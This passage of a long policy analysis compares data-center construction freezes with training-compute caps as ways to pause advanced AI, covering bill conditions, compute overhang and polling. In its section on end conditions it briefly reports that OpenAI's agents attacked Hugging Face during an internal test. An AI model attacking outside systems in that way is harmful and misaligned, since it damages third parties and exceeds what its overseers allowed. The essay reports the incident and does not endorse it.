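|---|---|---|
| Federal approval of AI products before release | Yes | A law's existence is easy to see, but not whether it makes products safe |
| Workers and the public share AI's economic gains | No | Payments are easy to check, but preventing job losses is not |
| New sites don't raise utility bills | No | Roughly, by tracing the costs each site causes |
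| New sites don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | No | Not on a strict reading |
| Affected communities can approve or reject each site | Not directly | Yes |
| New sites get no government subsidy | No | Mostly, apart from disputes over discounted power or land |
| New sites create union jobs with strong labor standards | No | Yes, from contracts and payrolls |
| A law expressly ends the freeze | No | Yes, by reading it |

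Only the first condition directly concerns whether AI is safe. Federal reviewers would have to make sure that AI products were "safe and effective", the standard in American drug law, and that they did not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Drug regulators can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, but no such trial could test whether a product threatens humanity's future. The condition also covers only the release of products, so a law could satisfy it without regulating training or internal tests, such as the one OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

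Part of the condition on workers is easy to check. Congress could meet it by taxing AI companies and paying the money out to the public. But the laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, and no law can ensure that an employer never replaces a clerk with software.

The effect on power bills is hard to judge for a different reason. A utility can charge a data center for the lines and substation it needs, but a large new customer can also push up the wholesale price that everyone in the region pays. Bills also rise with fuel prices and storm repairs, so the two sides would argue over how much of an increase came from the data center. The environmental condition is even stricter. Almost any large building does some harm to the environment, so construction could resume only if Congress read the clause as a demand for clean power and pollution limits.

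The bill doesn't name anyone to certify that its conditions have been met. In practice, the eighth condition, a clause ending the freeze, would determine whether the freeze ended. If Congress passed laws on the other seven subjects without that clause, the freeze would continue. Congress could also end the freeze with a one-sentence repeal, because a later law overrides an earlier one, so the first seven conditions serve more as a list of the sponsors' demands than as binding requirements.

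S. 4214 would ban exports of AI hardware to each country until that country had laws comparable to those the bill requires. This ban would not end with the freeze, so American construction could resume while chip exports to most of the world remained banned.

The 2025 statement on superintelligence called for scientific consensus and public support. The bill mentions these only in its findings and makes neither a condition for lifting the freeze.

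### Hawley's condition

Senator Josh Hawley's spokesperson said a data center moratorium should last until Congress passed "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases". In November 2026 Hawley urged fellow Republicans to pass a moratorium before they lost their Senate majority. He was the first Republican senator to call for one, according to a Washington Examiner article reposted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes the call as a reaction to heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections.

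Hawley's condition for ending the moratorium has nothing to do with AI safety, though he worries enough about safety to have sponsored the 2025 bill on testing advanced models. Another of his bills, the GRID Act, might meet that condition. He introduced it in February with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and it would make data centers of 20 MW or more supply their own power. It would also give households priority over data centers for electricity, according to KCUR's *Missouri Sen. Josh Hawley wants data centers to build their own power* (2026). But it might not keep rates stable, because data centers that burned gas would compete for fuel with the power plants that serve everyone else.

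Congress could also end a freeze in exchange for weaker protections. The House has overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the full cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). That requirement falls well short of guaranteeing rates. In March President Trump invited technology companies to the White House to promise to develop their own power generation. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Sanders dismissed such promises as voluntary assurances. Lawmakers who wanted to end a freeze might still accept them.

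### A study in New York and an audit in Texas

New York's freeze ends when the state's Department of Public Service submits a final environmental impact statement and its findings, according to Davis Polk. The department must study energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities (ISOC LIVE, 2026, *New York State E.O. 62*). It doesn't have to study AI safety. The freeze would end even if the report predicted serious harm.

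New York's order ends the pause when the study is finished, which could happen before any new standards take effect. CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* reported instead that the ban would lift once officials had finalized their standards. Governor Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but a slow department could keep the freeze going much longer. The legislature's bill, by contrast, would impose a one-year moratorium from a fixed effective date, according to Anderson Kill (2026). Developers would know when they could resume, though the state may not have learned enough by then.

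Texas officials interpreted their own condition for ending a pause loosely. In September, Governor Abbott told the state's environmental agency to withhold data center permits until the grid operator, ERCOT, "completes its review". On November 13, his office notified the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and permitting resumed. ERCOT had received answers from 93 percent of 465 projects, according to a Texas Tribune story distributed through the Associated Press, but it had not yet reported its full findings, which are due on December 10.

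Abbott had also instructed the agency to approve only audited data centers that followed his directives, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara were among the operators that had signed up to his terms a week after the grid pause began (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). One of the first permits after the agency resumed permitting went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data center.

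The grid pause continues, and state utility commissioners plan to discuss ERCOT's reports on December 17, according to the National Law Review. By January, developers may be waiting for legislation rather than an audit. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott in November, promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws.

### A new department, a consensus or a solution

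The pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would last until a new federal AI regulator is "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This condition is about AI safety, but it doesn't require progress on safety. The regulator could open, publish weak rules and end the pause without anyone having found a better way to control advanced AI. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence has no end condition.

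The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives a rough idea of how long the pause might last. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, it opened a year later, and it issued its main rule on mortgage lending in January 2013. At that pace, the pause would last two and a half years. The bureau spent its first months without a director because Senate Republicans blocked the nominee. Opponents of an AI department could do the same, but that would prolong the pause. A president who disliked the pause would do better to staff the department quickly and have it write lenient rules.

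A ban on the 2025 statement's terms could not end merely because a government had set up an agency. Scientists would have to agree broadly that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and the public would have to want it. The statement doesn't name a panel to declare the consensus or a vote to measure the public's consent. A government that adopted these conditions would have to decide, for example, whether scientists employed by AI companies count, and whether a poll is enough or the public must vote.

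Scher and colleagues set the most demanding terms. Their draft treaty would delay superintelligence until the critical problems of alignment, making an AI system's goals match what people want, are solved. They think this could take decades. In the meantime, the treaty's Executive Council could relax the cap in steps by changing the FLOP thresholds. But the United States and China would both have to believe that the problems were solved, and researchers don't yet agree on what would prove it.

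### When the conditions come apart

A country could solve its electricity problem without solving its AI problem, or the reverse. The table below shows what would happen to three kinds of pause. Here, "safety met" means that a federal regulator has issued rules and can review models.

| Environment and power bills | Safety | Freeze over power and environment only | S. 4214 | Sanders and Casar pause |
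|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Ends | Continues until Congress acts on workers, subsidies and the rest | Ends |
| Met | Unmet | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Unmet | Met | Continues | Continues | Ends |
| Unmet | Unmet | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Suppose a developer wants to build a 500 MW data center in a sunny state. Solar panels there average about a quarter of their maximum output, so the developer installs 2,000 MW of panels and enough batteries to run through the night. The site needs nothing from the grid, no household pays for it, and it emits almost nothing while running. It satisfies Hawley and would probably satisfy most environmental regulators. It can also power about 357,000 H100s, which could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. If sites like this became the rule, a freeze meant only to address power would end without any progress on AI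 safety.

S. 4214 would keep the solar site closed, because Congress would not yet have required federal approval of AI products. But requiring approval of every AI product would be far more contentious than restricting data centers, which has support in both parties. Congress could therefore pass the power-bill rules, add a sentence ending the freeze, and leave safety for later.

Suppose the new AI department has finished its rulebook. Developers submit their training plans, outside evaluators test the models for dangerous abilities, and the department has rejected a few. Meanwhile, a utility is building power lines for new data centers and charging every household for them. The Sanders and Casar pause would be over, but S. 4214 would still stop construction, even for a company whose models had passed every test. Sanders's Senate office announced this freeze as a way "to ensure the safety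 of humanity", but by then most of its remaining conditions would have little to do with that. There may still be good reasons to keep a freeze to protect people's electricity bills.

If neither set of conditions is met, both pauses continue. Even if both are met, S. 4214 would still require laws on unions, subsidies and sharing wealth. Those may be worthwhile aims, but failure to pass a labor law could prolong the bill's pause after AI is safe and power bills are stable.

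### How Singapore and Dublin reopened

Singapore stopped releasing state land for new data centers in 2019, and by 2020 data centers were using about 7 percent of the country's electricity. In January 2022 the government said it would lift the freeze, and that July it invited bids for about 60 MW of new capacity. Bidders had to design sites that drew no more than 1.3 units of electricity for each unit that reached the computers, and to show how their projects would benefit Singapore's economy.

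The government received more than 20 proposals. In July 2023 it chose four, totaling about 80 MW, from Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership between AirTrunk and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 MW more. A second round of bidding opened in December 2025 and added a requirement that half of a site's energy come from green sources.

Concern about power shortages led to Dublin's freeze. In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to judge each data center application partly by whether the local grid had room and whether the site could supply its own power. EirGrid, the transmission operator, then indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centers around Dublin until 2028. Existing contracts remained valid, so capacity kept growing. Data centers used 14 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 percent in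 2024.

The regulator reopened the application process with new rules in December 2025. A new data center must have generators or batteries at or near the site that can match its full demand and also supply the wider market. Within six years, it must match at least 80 percent of its yearly electricity use with new renewable power produced in Ireland. Grid companies may still take local shortages into account, so the rules don't guarantee a connection in Dublin.

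Both freezes eased after three or four years, when officials set energy terms that rich companies could meet. AI safety was not among the terms, although Microsoft and ByteDance both develop large AI models. Both freezes began before ChatGPT came out, and neither government was trying to slow AI, so they don't show how officials would end a freeze imposed out of fear of AI. Still, their energy terms show that the solar site above is close to real policy. New York officials are already considering making data centers pay for new clean power or batteries, according to ISOC LIVE.

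### The jump after a cap

The way a pause ends also affects how fast AI advances afterwards. Under a cap, companies can keep buying chips, use them to serve customers during the pause, and switch them to training the day it ends. Researchers call this accumulated capacity a compute overhang.

The size of the largest possible training run is proportional to the number and speed of the chips available. If the fleet's total speed grows g-fold each year and the cap lasts T years, the largest possible run grows during the pause by a factor of about

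g^T.

If growth is 2.5 times a year and the cap lasts two years, the factor is 2.5^2, or about six. This holds if a company devotes the same share of its chips to the run, for the same length of time, as it would have before the cap.

| Yearly growth of the fleet | One-year cap | Two-year cap | Four-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 6 | 39 |
| 3.4 times | 3.4 | 12 | 134 |

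The sixfold figure compares the largest training run possible when the cap ends with the largest possible when it began. The jump from the cap could be much bigger. Suppose companies had been training models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP when Congress imposed a limit of 10^25. If Congress lifted the limit two years later, they could train with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 300 times the limit.

Better training methods would add to the jump. At the low estimate of a threefold gain each year, methods would improve ninefold during a two-year pause. Combining that with a sixfold larger training run would be like using about 56 times as much computation as before the pause. Developers could apply the better methods to small models during the cap, so part of the gain would appear gradually, but they would get the full effect only when they could also train large models.

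The worry is that a 300-fold step would leave the models in between untested, so a developer would lose many of the chances that gradual scaling gives it to find problems in one model before training the next. OpenAI made a version of this argument in February 2023, writing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that developing advanced AI sooner could mean a smaller compute overhang and a more gradual takeoff. The huge data centers that OpenAI has since helped to finance would enlarge the overhang from any later cap.

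### Is the overhang a good reason not to pause?

Without a pause, AI companies would have made the same 56-fold gain over the same two years, if the fleet and methods had grown at the same rates. On these assumptions, lifting the cap would bring developers only to the level they would otherwise have reached, and they would get there late because a large training run takes months. The drawback of the overhang is that the change would be abrupt, which has to be weighed against two extra years for safety research and for setting up a regulator. If nobody used those years well, the pause could easily leave people worse off.

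The fleet would probably also grow more slowly. Companies buy chips partly to train larger models, and a cap would remove that reason. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, the two-year factor would drop from six to just over two. But customer demand might keep growth high, and a company that expected the cap to end soon would have good reason to stock up. Over longer periods, the formula gives implausible results. Ten years at 2.5 times a year gives a factor of about 9,500, and no country would build the power plants such a fleet would need if it could not use the chips for training.

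Methods might also improve more slowly if researchers can learn little from small experiments. The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose would leave fewer improved methods to apply when their cap ended.

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, looked for other technologies that had leapt ahead to make up for a pause and found no good example, which is somewhat reassuring. But few of those technologies had anything like a growing stock of general-purpose chips that owners could switch to the banned use within days.

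A regulator could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in stages. If the limit started at 10^25 FLOP and doubled every six months, it would reach 3 × 10^27 in a little over four years. At each stage, inspectors could test a new generation of models before the limit rose again. The Sanders and Casar bill would allow something similar, because developers would need federal approval for advanced systems after the pause. The department could approve one moderately larger model at a time, although the bill's condition for ending the pause doesn't require it to.

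Overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a cap that ends all at once than to caps in general, and it is stronger the longer the cap lasts. In the table, a one-year cap at 2.5 times growth adds about as much as a normal year of progress, while a four-year cap that ended overnight would be hard to manage.

### After a freeze

A freeze would leave much less unused capacity behind. If regulators strictly limited upgrades, the fleet would barely grow, so the largest possible training run would be about the same size at the end of the freeze as at the start. Training methods would still improve, perhaps ninefold in two years. But because a freeze doesn't restrict training, companies could use those improvements in their largest models as they came along, rather than all at once when the freeze ended.

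If owners could swap in newer chips, the fleet's capacity would grow somewhat during the freeze. If computation per watt rose 40 percent a year, replacing every chip would roughly double capacity in two years. Owners would use that added capacity right away too.

New data centers would take years to open after a freeze ended. At the pace Texas developers expected in 2026, a developer that first applied in 2029, after a two-year freeze, might not open a data center until 2032 or 2033. S. 4214 could lengthen the wait, because communities would have the right to reject sites and developers would have to meet the rules on power, pollution and labor.

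Half-built sites are the main exception, because crews could return as soon as the freeze ended. SemiAnalysis found 22 gigawatts of American data centers under construction. If most of that capacity sat unfinished for two years and then opened within months, the increase would be large and sudden. The owners would still need chips, though. Few companies would store billions of dollars' worth while newer ones came out, and chipmakers would probably have cut production or found other buyers.

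Developers could also do some of the slow work during the freeze. The bill bans construction and upgrading, so they could still buy land, sign power contracts and order transformers. They would do more of this if they were more confident about the end date. New York's legislature would give them that date in advance, but under S. 4214 they would have to guess when Congress might act.

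## Public understanding and support

Whether Congress adopts either bill depends partly on voters, who have had more reason to form opinions about data centers than about training runs. People who live near a data center can hear its fans and watch their power bills, and the developer usually has to face them at a public hearing before building. A training run of 10^25 FLOP can take place in an existing building without a hearing or public notice. Data centers are therefore more legible, meaning that ordinary people can more easily see what a law would restrict. If legibility matters in politics, its effect should appear in petitions, votes and polls.

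### A petition in Upper Sandusky

In 2025 Smartland Energy proposed a data center project worth about $900 million in Upper Sandusky, a small city in Ohio. Angela Huffman, a resident and president of the advocacy group Farm Action, described the local response in Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Residents filled public meetings until Smartland withdrew its zoning request. Then, with lawyers from the group Conserve Ohio, they drafted a change to the city charter that would ban data centers above 25 MW.

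On August 3, 2026, the residents handed in 301 signatures. Officials accepted 192, 20 short of the 212 the charter required. With hours left before the deadline, the residents collected another 50, and officials accepted 37 of them. In November, more than 76 percent of voters approved the ban.

People who wanted to stop a large training run could not have done this. A city charter does not govern what a company computes in another state, and companies don't usually announce when a run is about to start.

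Local campaigns against data centers are common. By May 2026, a tracking website had counted at least 268 opposition groups with over 300,000 people across 37 states, according to Mother Jones' *Turns out, nobody wants a data center in their backyard* (2026). More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centers, according to Heatmap Pro figures in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

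### The November votes

On November 3, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts run as high as 47, probably because trackers disagree about whether to include measures such as a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. All the counts show one defeat. In Harwood, North Dakota, voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

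Across all the ballot measures, 77 percent of voters chose to restrict data centers, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centers by two to one and also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta project a year earlier (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*).

These towns are not a fair sample of the country. Nearly half the measures were in Ohio, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of them, so the question mostly came up where opponents had already organized. Many of the measures were also fairly narrow. Several apply only to data centers above 25 MW or last only 180 days, and one in Kansas bans only sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

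In 2026 exit polls, large majorities of voters nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed a data center in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republicans opposed one too, although they still mainly voted for Republican candidates. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show which one mattered to voters.

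### Polls on data centers

A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found 66 percent of respondents against building more data centers in the United States and 72 percent against building them in their own communities, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). The gap of only six points suggests that most people who oppose data centers nearby also oppose building more elsewhere in the country.

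People can dislike new data centers without wanting a law against them. Support was lower on a question closer to a freeze. In June, a plurality of Americans, but not a majority, said the country should stop building data centers (Draeger, 2026, *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*).

In polls for the news outlet Heatmap, the share of Americans opposed to a nearby data center rose from 42 percent in September 2025 to 51 percent in February and 71 percent in May, according to News Ghana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers*. By August it was 75 percent.

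The wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. Napolitan News Service (2026) told people that data centers power the high-speed internet they use for remote work, telehealth and streaming. It then asked, "Would you favor or oppose a new data center being built in your community?" More people were in favor than against. In a Gallup poll published a week later, seven in ten people were against having an AI data center in their area, as reported by Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. The polls used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole difference. A February poll for POLITICO also found that opinions changed when the question linked data centers to President Trump, according to Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*

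The table also includes surveys by Quinnipiac University, reported in Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), and by the University of Pennsylvania, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

| Pollster and date (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
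|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 adults | An AI data center in their community | 65% against |
| Napolitan, May 5–6 | 1,000 registered voters | A data center in their community, described without mentioning AI | 49% for, 40% against |
| Gallup, published May 13 | Adults | An AI data center in their area | About 70% against, 48% strongly |
| Heatmap, May 15–28 | 4,118 registered voters | A data center near their home | 71% against |
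| Annenberg, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in their area | 61% against, 14% for, 25% neither |
| Heatmap, mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | A data center near their community | 75% against |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, published October 21 | Adults | More data centers in the country; in their community | 66% against; 72% against |

Opinions may depend on wording partly because the subject is new to most people. In a June survey of 2,023 adults, only 16 percent felt they knew a lot about data centers. The survey's main result was that more than twice as many people opposed a local data center as favored one, but the headline of CBS News' article about it, *More favor than oppose data centers in their area* (2026), reverses this.

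### How much of the opposition is about AI

Most opponents of data centers give local reasons. In Gallup's poll, half of them mentioned resources such as water and energy, 22 percent quality of life, and about a fifth higher costs, according to Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows*. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports similar answers from an August survey of 1,000 adults. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent raised environmental harm, and 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the companies behind it. Open-ended answers show what comes to mind first, so they could understate a worry about AI that people would confirm if asked directly.

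Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, but views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. People who used AI almost every day were about as likely to oppose a local data center as people who never used it (60 and 64 percent). Huffman fits this pattern. She told reporters that she does not oppose AI in general but objects to tax breaks for developers and to how little say residents get.

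The CBS exit poll found that people who think AI does more harm than good oppose having a data center nearby, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. People who dislike AI may be more likely to oppose a data center, but growing dislike of AI can't explain why opposition rose so fast in 2026.

The best evidence that concerns about AI itself affect support for data center bans comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Given a choice between banning local data centers and allowing them with no special rules on AI, 57 percent chose the ban. Support for the ban fell by a third, to 38 percent, when the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to follow safety, security, transparency and job-protection rules. None of those rules would reduce a data center's noise or water use.

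This seems to show that many opponents would accept a building in exchange for rules on AI. But some people will choose any option that sounds like a compromise. The institute also used volunteers from online panels, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. A better experiment would compare AI rules with limits on water use and noise to see which wins over more opponents.

### Polls on pausing AI

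About as many people support a pause on advanced AI as oppose data centers. In September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the plan by Sanders and Casar to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, 68 percent supported the plan and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 percent supported it. Because the question covered both parts of the plan, some supporters might have wanted only the ban.

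Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports an earlier question about a pause alone, in which 67 percent supported a temporary pause on systems that can "outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place". The question began with the statement that some experts had proposed the idea, and it included no argument against it.

Support for a pause drops sharply when people can choose something milder. After the White House and technology companies agreed on voluntary safety measures in late September, Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of powerful AI, and only 30 percent chose a pause, according to Sada El-Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports a September poll of 2,051 adults, which found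 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

| Pollster and date | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July 30–August 4, 2025 (1,509 adults) | Support or oppose a temporary pause | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a pause and a superintelligence ban | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban AI more powerful than today's until it is proven safe, or have no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
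| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | Pause, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 30% pause, 47% slow, 14% keep, 5% speed up |

People also preferred a ban on data centers to no rules, but many switched to rules when given that option. So the 68 percent who backed the Sanders and Casar plan probably include many who would be at least as happy with mandatory standards.

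Requiring government approval for AI models has broader support than a pause. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65 percent preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, and 22 percent preferred voluntary review. Sixty-four percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans supported a formal review before release. The approval requirement in the Sanders and Casar bill, which would apply after the pause, may be the easiest part of the bill to pass.

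Support for a pause is also weak evidence of support for a training-compute cap. Verasight's question did not mention any way to carry out a pause. The AI Policy Institute found that 86 percent of voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI, but acknowledges that its question "did not specify a mechanism". Someone who answers yes to either question might want a training-compute cap, a construction freeze, a licensing system or a measure that no legislator has proposed.

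In an October poll, 57 percent of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and megawatt caps on the largest data centers, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). A comparable question about training might ask whether the government should forbid companies to train a model with more than half the computation used to train GPT-4. It should also give the main objection, that Chinese companies might continue. Without such a poll, a legislator can only guess whether two thirds of voters support a 10^25 FLOP limit.

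### Who supports each measure

The campaign against data centers brings together people who agree on little else. Environmental groups wrote the first national call for a freeze. In Memphis, Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution fought xAI's data center over air quality and the lack of public oversight. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, says people he canvasses bring up utility bills and data centers "almost every time", according to a Capital B story that Mother Jones republished. Rural voters, who often vote Republican, opposed a local data center by a 63-point margin in Heatmap's August poll.

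Labor unions have generally been more favorable to data centers because of the construction jobs and wages, according to TechRadar. A freeze would immediately put some union construction workers out of work. Office workers' unions have a different interest, since AI running in those buildings could eventually replace their members. S. 4214 is meant to appeal to both groups by requiring union jobs on new sites and protection against displacement, but construction workers would not get those jobs until the freeze ended.

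Support for limiting the development of AI itself comes more from people who know the technology well. Bengio and Hinton signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and several current employees of AI companies publicly endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself. Such employees can explain to legislators what happens during a training run, but they are a much smaller group than the people who pay electricity bills.

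Some campaigners support both measures. William Lawrence, who cofounded the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, won a Democratic nomination for the House in Michigan partly by opposing data centers. In September he called for a pause on both AI models and data center construction. Sanders has also found some common ground with the right, attending a conference on AI risk alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

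The technology industry has more reason to unite against a freeze than against a cap. The Data Center Coalition, which represents builders and operators, warns towns that they will lose jobs and tax revenue. Another industry group responded to the November votes by promising to protect local power and water supplies. But some leaders of AI companies have called for slower development so that regulation can catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A company could hold that view and still want more data centers to serve its customers.

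Opponents concerned about national security argue that China would keep developing AI under either measure. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, called the data center moratorium "China First", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. The argument has had mixed success with voters. In Quinnipiac's autumn poll, 69 percent said it was important to keep competing with China, but 81 percent put safety ahead of staying in the lead.

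In a May poll by the policy group Rainey Center, 48 percent of voters wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first even if that meant more data centers overseas, while 28 percent wanted to make building at home easier. Putting local concerns first makes sense for someone worried about a power bill, but it would do little to address fears about superintelligence, because a model trained abroad could be just as dangerous.

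### Sponsors in Congress

Sanders, an independent, leads both bills in the Senate, and Democrats lead them in the House. The House version of the freeze started with nine cosponsors, about 2 percent of the House. Hawley, a Republican, also wants a moratorium, but mostly because of electricity bills.

Other Democrats who might run for president have been cautious. In August reporters asked them whether they supported Sanders's proposed pause on AI and a moratorium on AI data centers. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes them as struggling to say how they would manage the technology's risks.

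After the midterms, at least a dozen Democrats proposed or endorsed narrower bills to ban data centers on public land, according to American Journal News. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members and leaders from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that it wants to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, which does not seem to amount to a pause.

The Senate has moved in the other direction since the election. In November, 73 senators voted to advance a bill that would loosen environmental permitting for energy projects. *Voters Just Rejected Data Centers and Big Tech*, an opinion article in The Nation, argues that the bill would also make data centers easier to build. Tribes, environmental justice groups and historic preservationists oppose the bill. Many of the senators who voted for it will leave in January, but the vote suggests that a movement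 can win 40 local elections without controlling Congress.

### Is legibility an advantage?

Even a well-designed cap has no effect unless Congress passes it, and the campaign against data centers has already changed laws and led to officials losing their jobs. Sanders has tried to use that opposition to slow the advance of AI, which he said in March was the reason his bill targeted data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). Citizens can also help enforce a construction freeze, as residents of Memphis did when they complained about xAI's gas turbines, but they can't see how much compute a training run uses. People who have fought one project already have a mailing list and a lawyer when the next AI bill comes up. If the AI Policy Institute's results are right, many of them would drop their opposition to a data center in exchange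 for rules on AI, which gives their representatives something to bargain with.

People who block a data center may mistakenly believe they have also dealt with AI. Voters in Sunbury, Ohio, blocked a $2 billion Amazon data center by banning sites larger than 25 MW. A site just under that size could still complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 16 days, and Amazon could use data centers it already owns elsewhere. The restrictions may even help companies that already own data centers, because they face less competition and can charge higher rents, according to the National Law Review.

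So far, voters show little sign of becoming complacent. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, almost the same share as in the spring, even though local restrictions had been spreading. In October, 64 percent of adults told the Associated Press and the research group NORC that AI was developing too fast. Pollsters could test for complacency directly by asking people living under a local ban whether it has made them feel safer from advanced AI.

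Legislators are more likely than voters to treat the problem as solved. Since most opponents of data centers talk about water, noise and electricity bills, a member of Congress could satisfy many of them by keeping the centers off public land and making developers pay for their own power. Neither step would delay a training run on chips a company already has.

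## How long each measure would last once adopted

Angry voters helped bring about several construction freezes in 2026, but a pause on AI may need to last for years. Once a law passes, many of its supporters turn to other causes, while the people who lose money under it keep lobbying. A construction freeze costs builders, counties and eventually every cloud customer money, while a training-compute cap mainly costs a few rich companies. The cap would therefore have fewer but better-organized opponents.

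### Jobs, taxes and scarce computing

Virginia's legislative audit commission estimates that data centers contribute 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, according to Getlen's *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (2026). Many of those jobs are in construction, so a freeze would eliminate them first. Data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, paid about $1.2 billion in property tax in fiscal 2026, roughly 39 percent of the county's budget, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026).

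A freeze on new buildings would not immediately reduce that revenue. But much of it comes from a tax on computer equipment, which loses taxable value every year. S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill to freeze construction, would also ban upgrades. If owners could not replace old servers, the county's revenue would fall even if every building stayed open.

Local opposition sometimes outweighs the promise of tax revenue, though. In October 2026 Amazon dropped a plan for four data center buildings in Loudoun after residents objected, even though it had paid $427 million for the land. Fewer towns and workers also depend on the industry in New York than in Virginia, since New York has 205 MW of large data centers in operation and Virginia has 17,378 MW, according to Getlen.

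Computing shortages would put pressure on a national construction freeze, as fuel shortages did on an earlier ban on offshore drilling. From 1982, Congress used its yearly spending bills to block new oil and gas leases off parts of the American coast, and later off most of it. The ban lasted 26 years, until Congress let it lapse in the fall of 2008, a few months after gasoline passed $4 a gallon. Computing prices are less visible to voters than gasoline prices, but banks, hospitals and software companies would notice an increase and could lobby against the freeze.

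### Deals on electricity

Most opponents of data centers give local reasons, so a good deal on power bills could satisfy many of them without slowing AI. In January 2026 the White House and 13 governors from both parties called for $15 billion of new power plants in the grid operator PJM's region. Data centers would pay for the plants "whether they show up and use the power or not", according to Heatmap's *How Trump Made an Electricity Price Deal With Democrats*.

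Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, joined Trump in July to promote another deal, meant to shield consumers from electricity costs near new data centers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia’s data center future* (2026) reports that Kemp also called a proposed halt in his state "insane".

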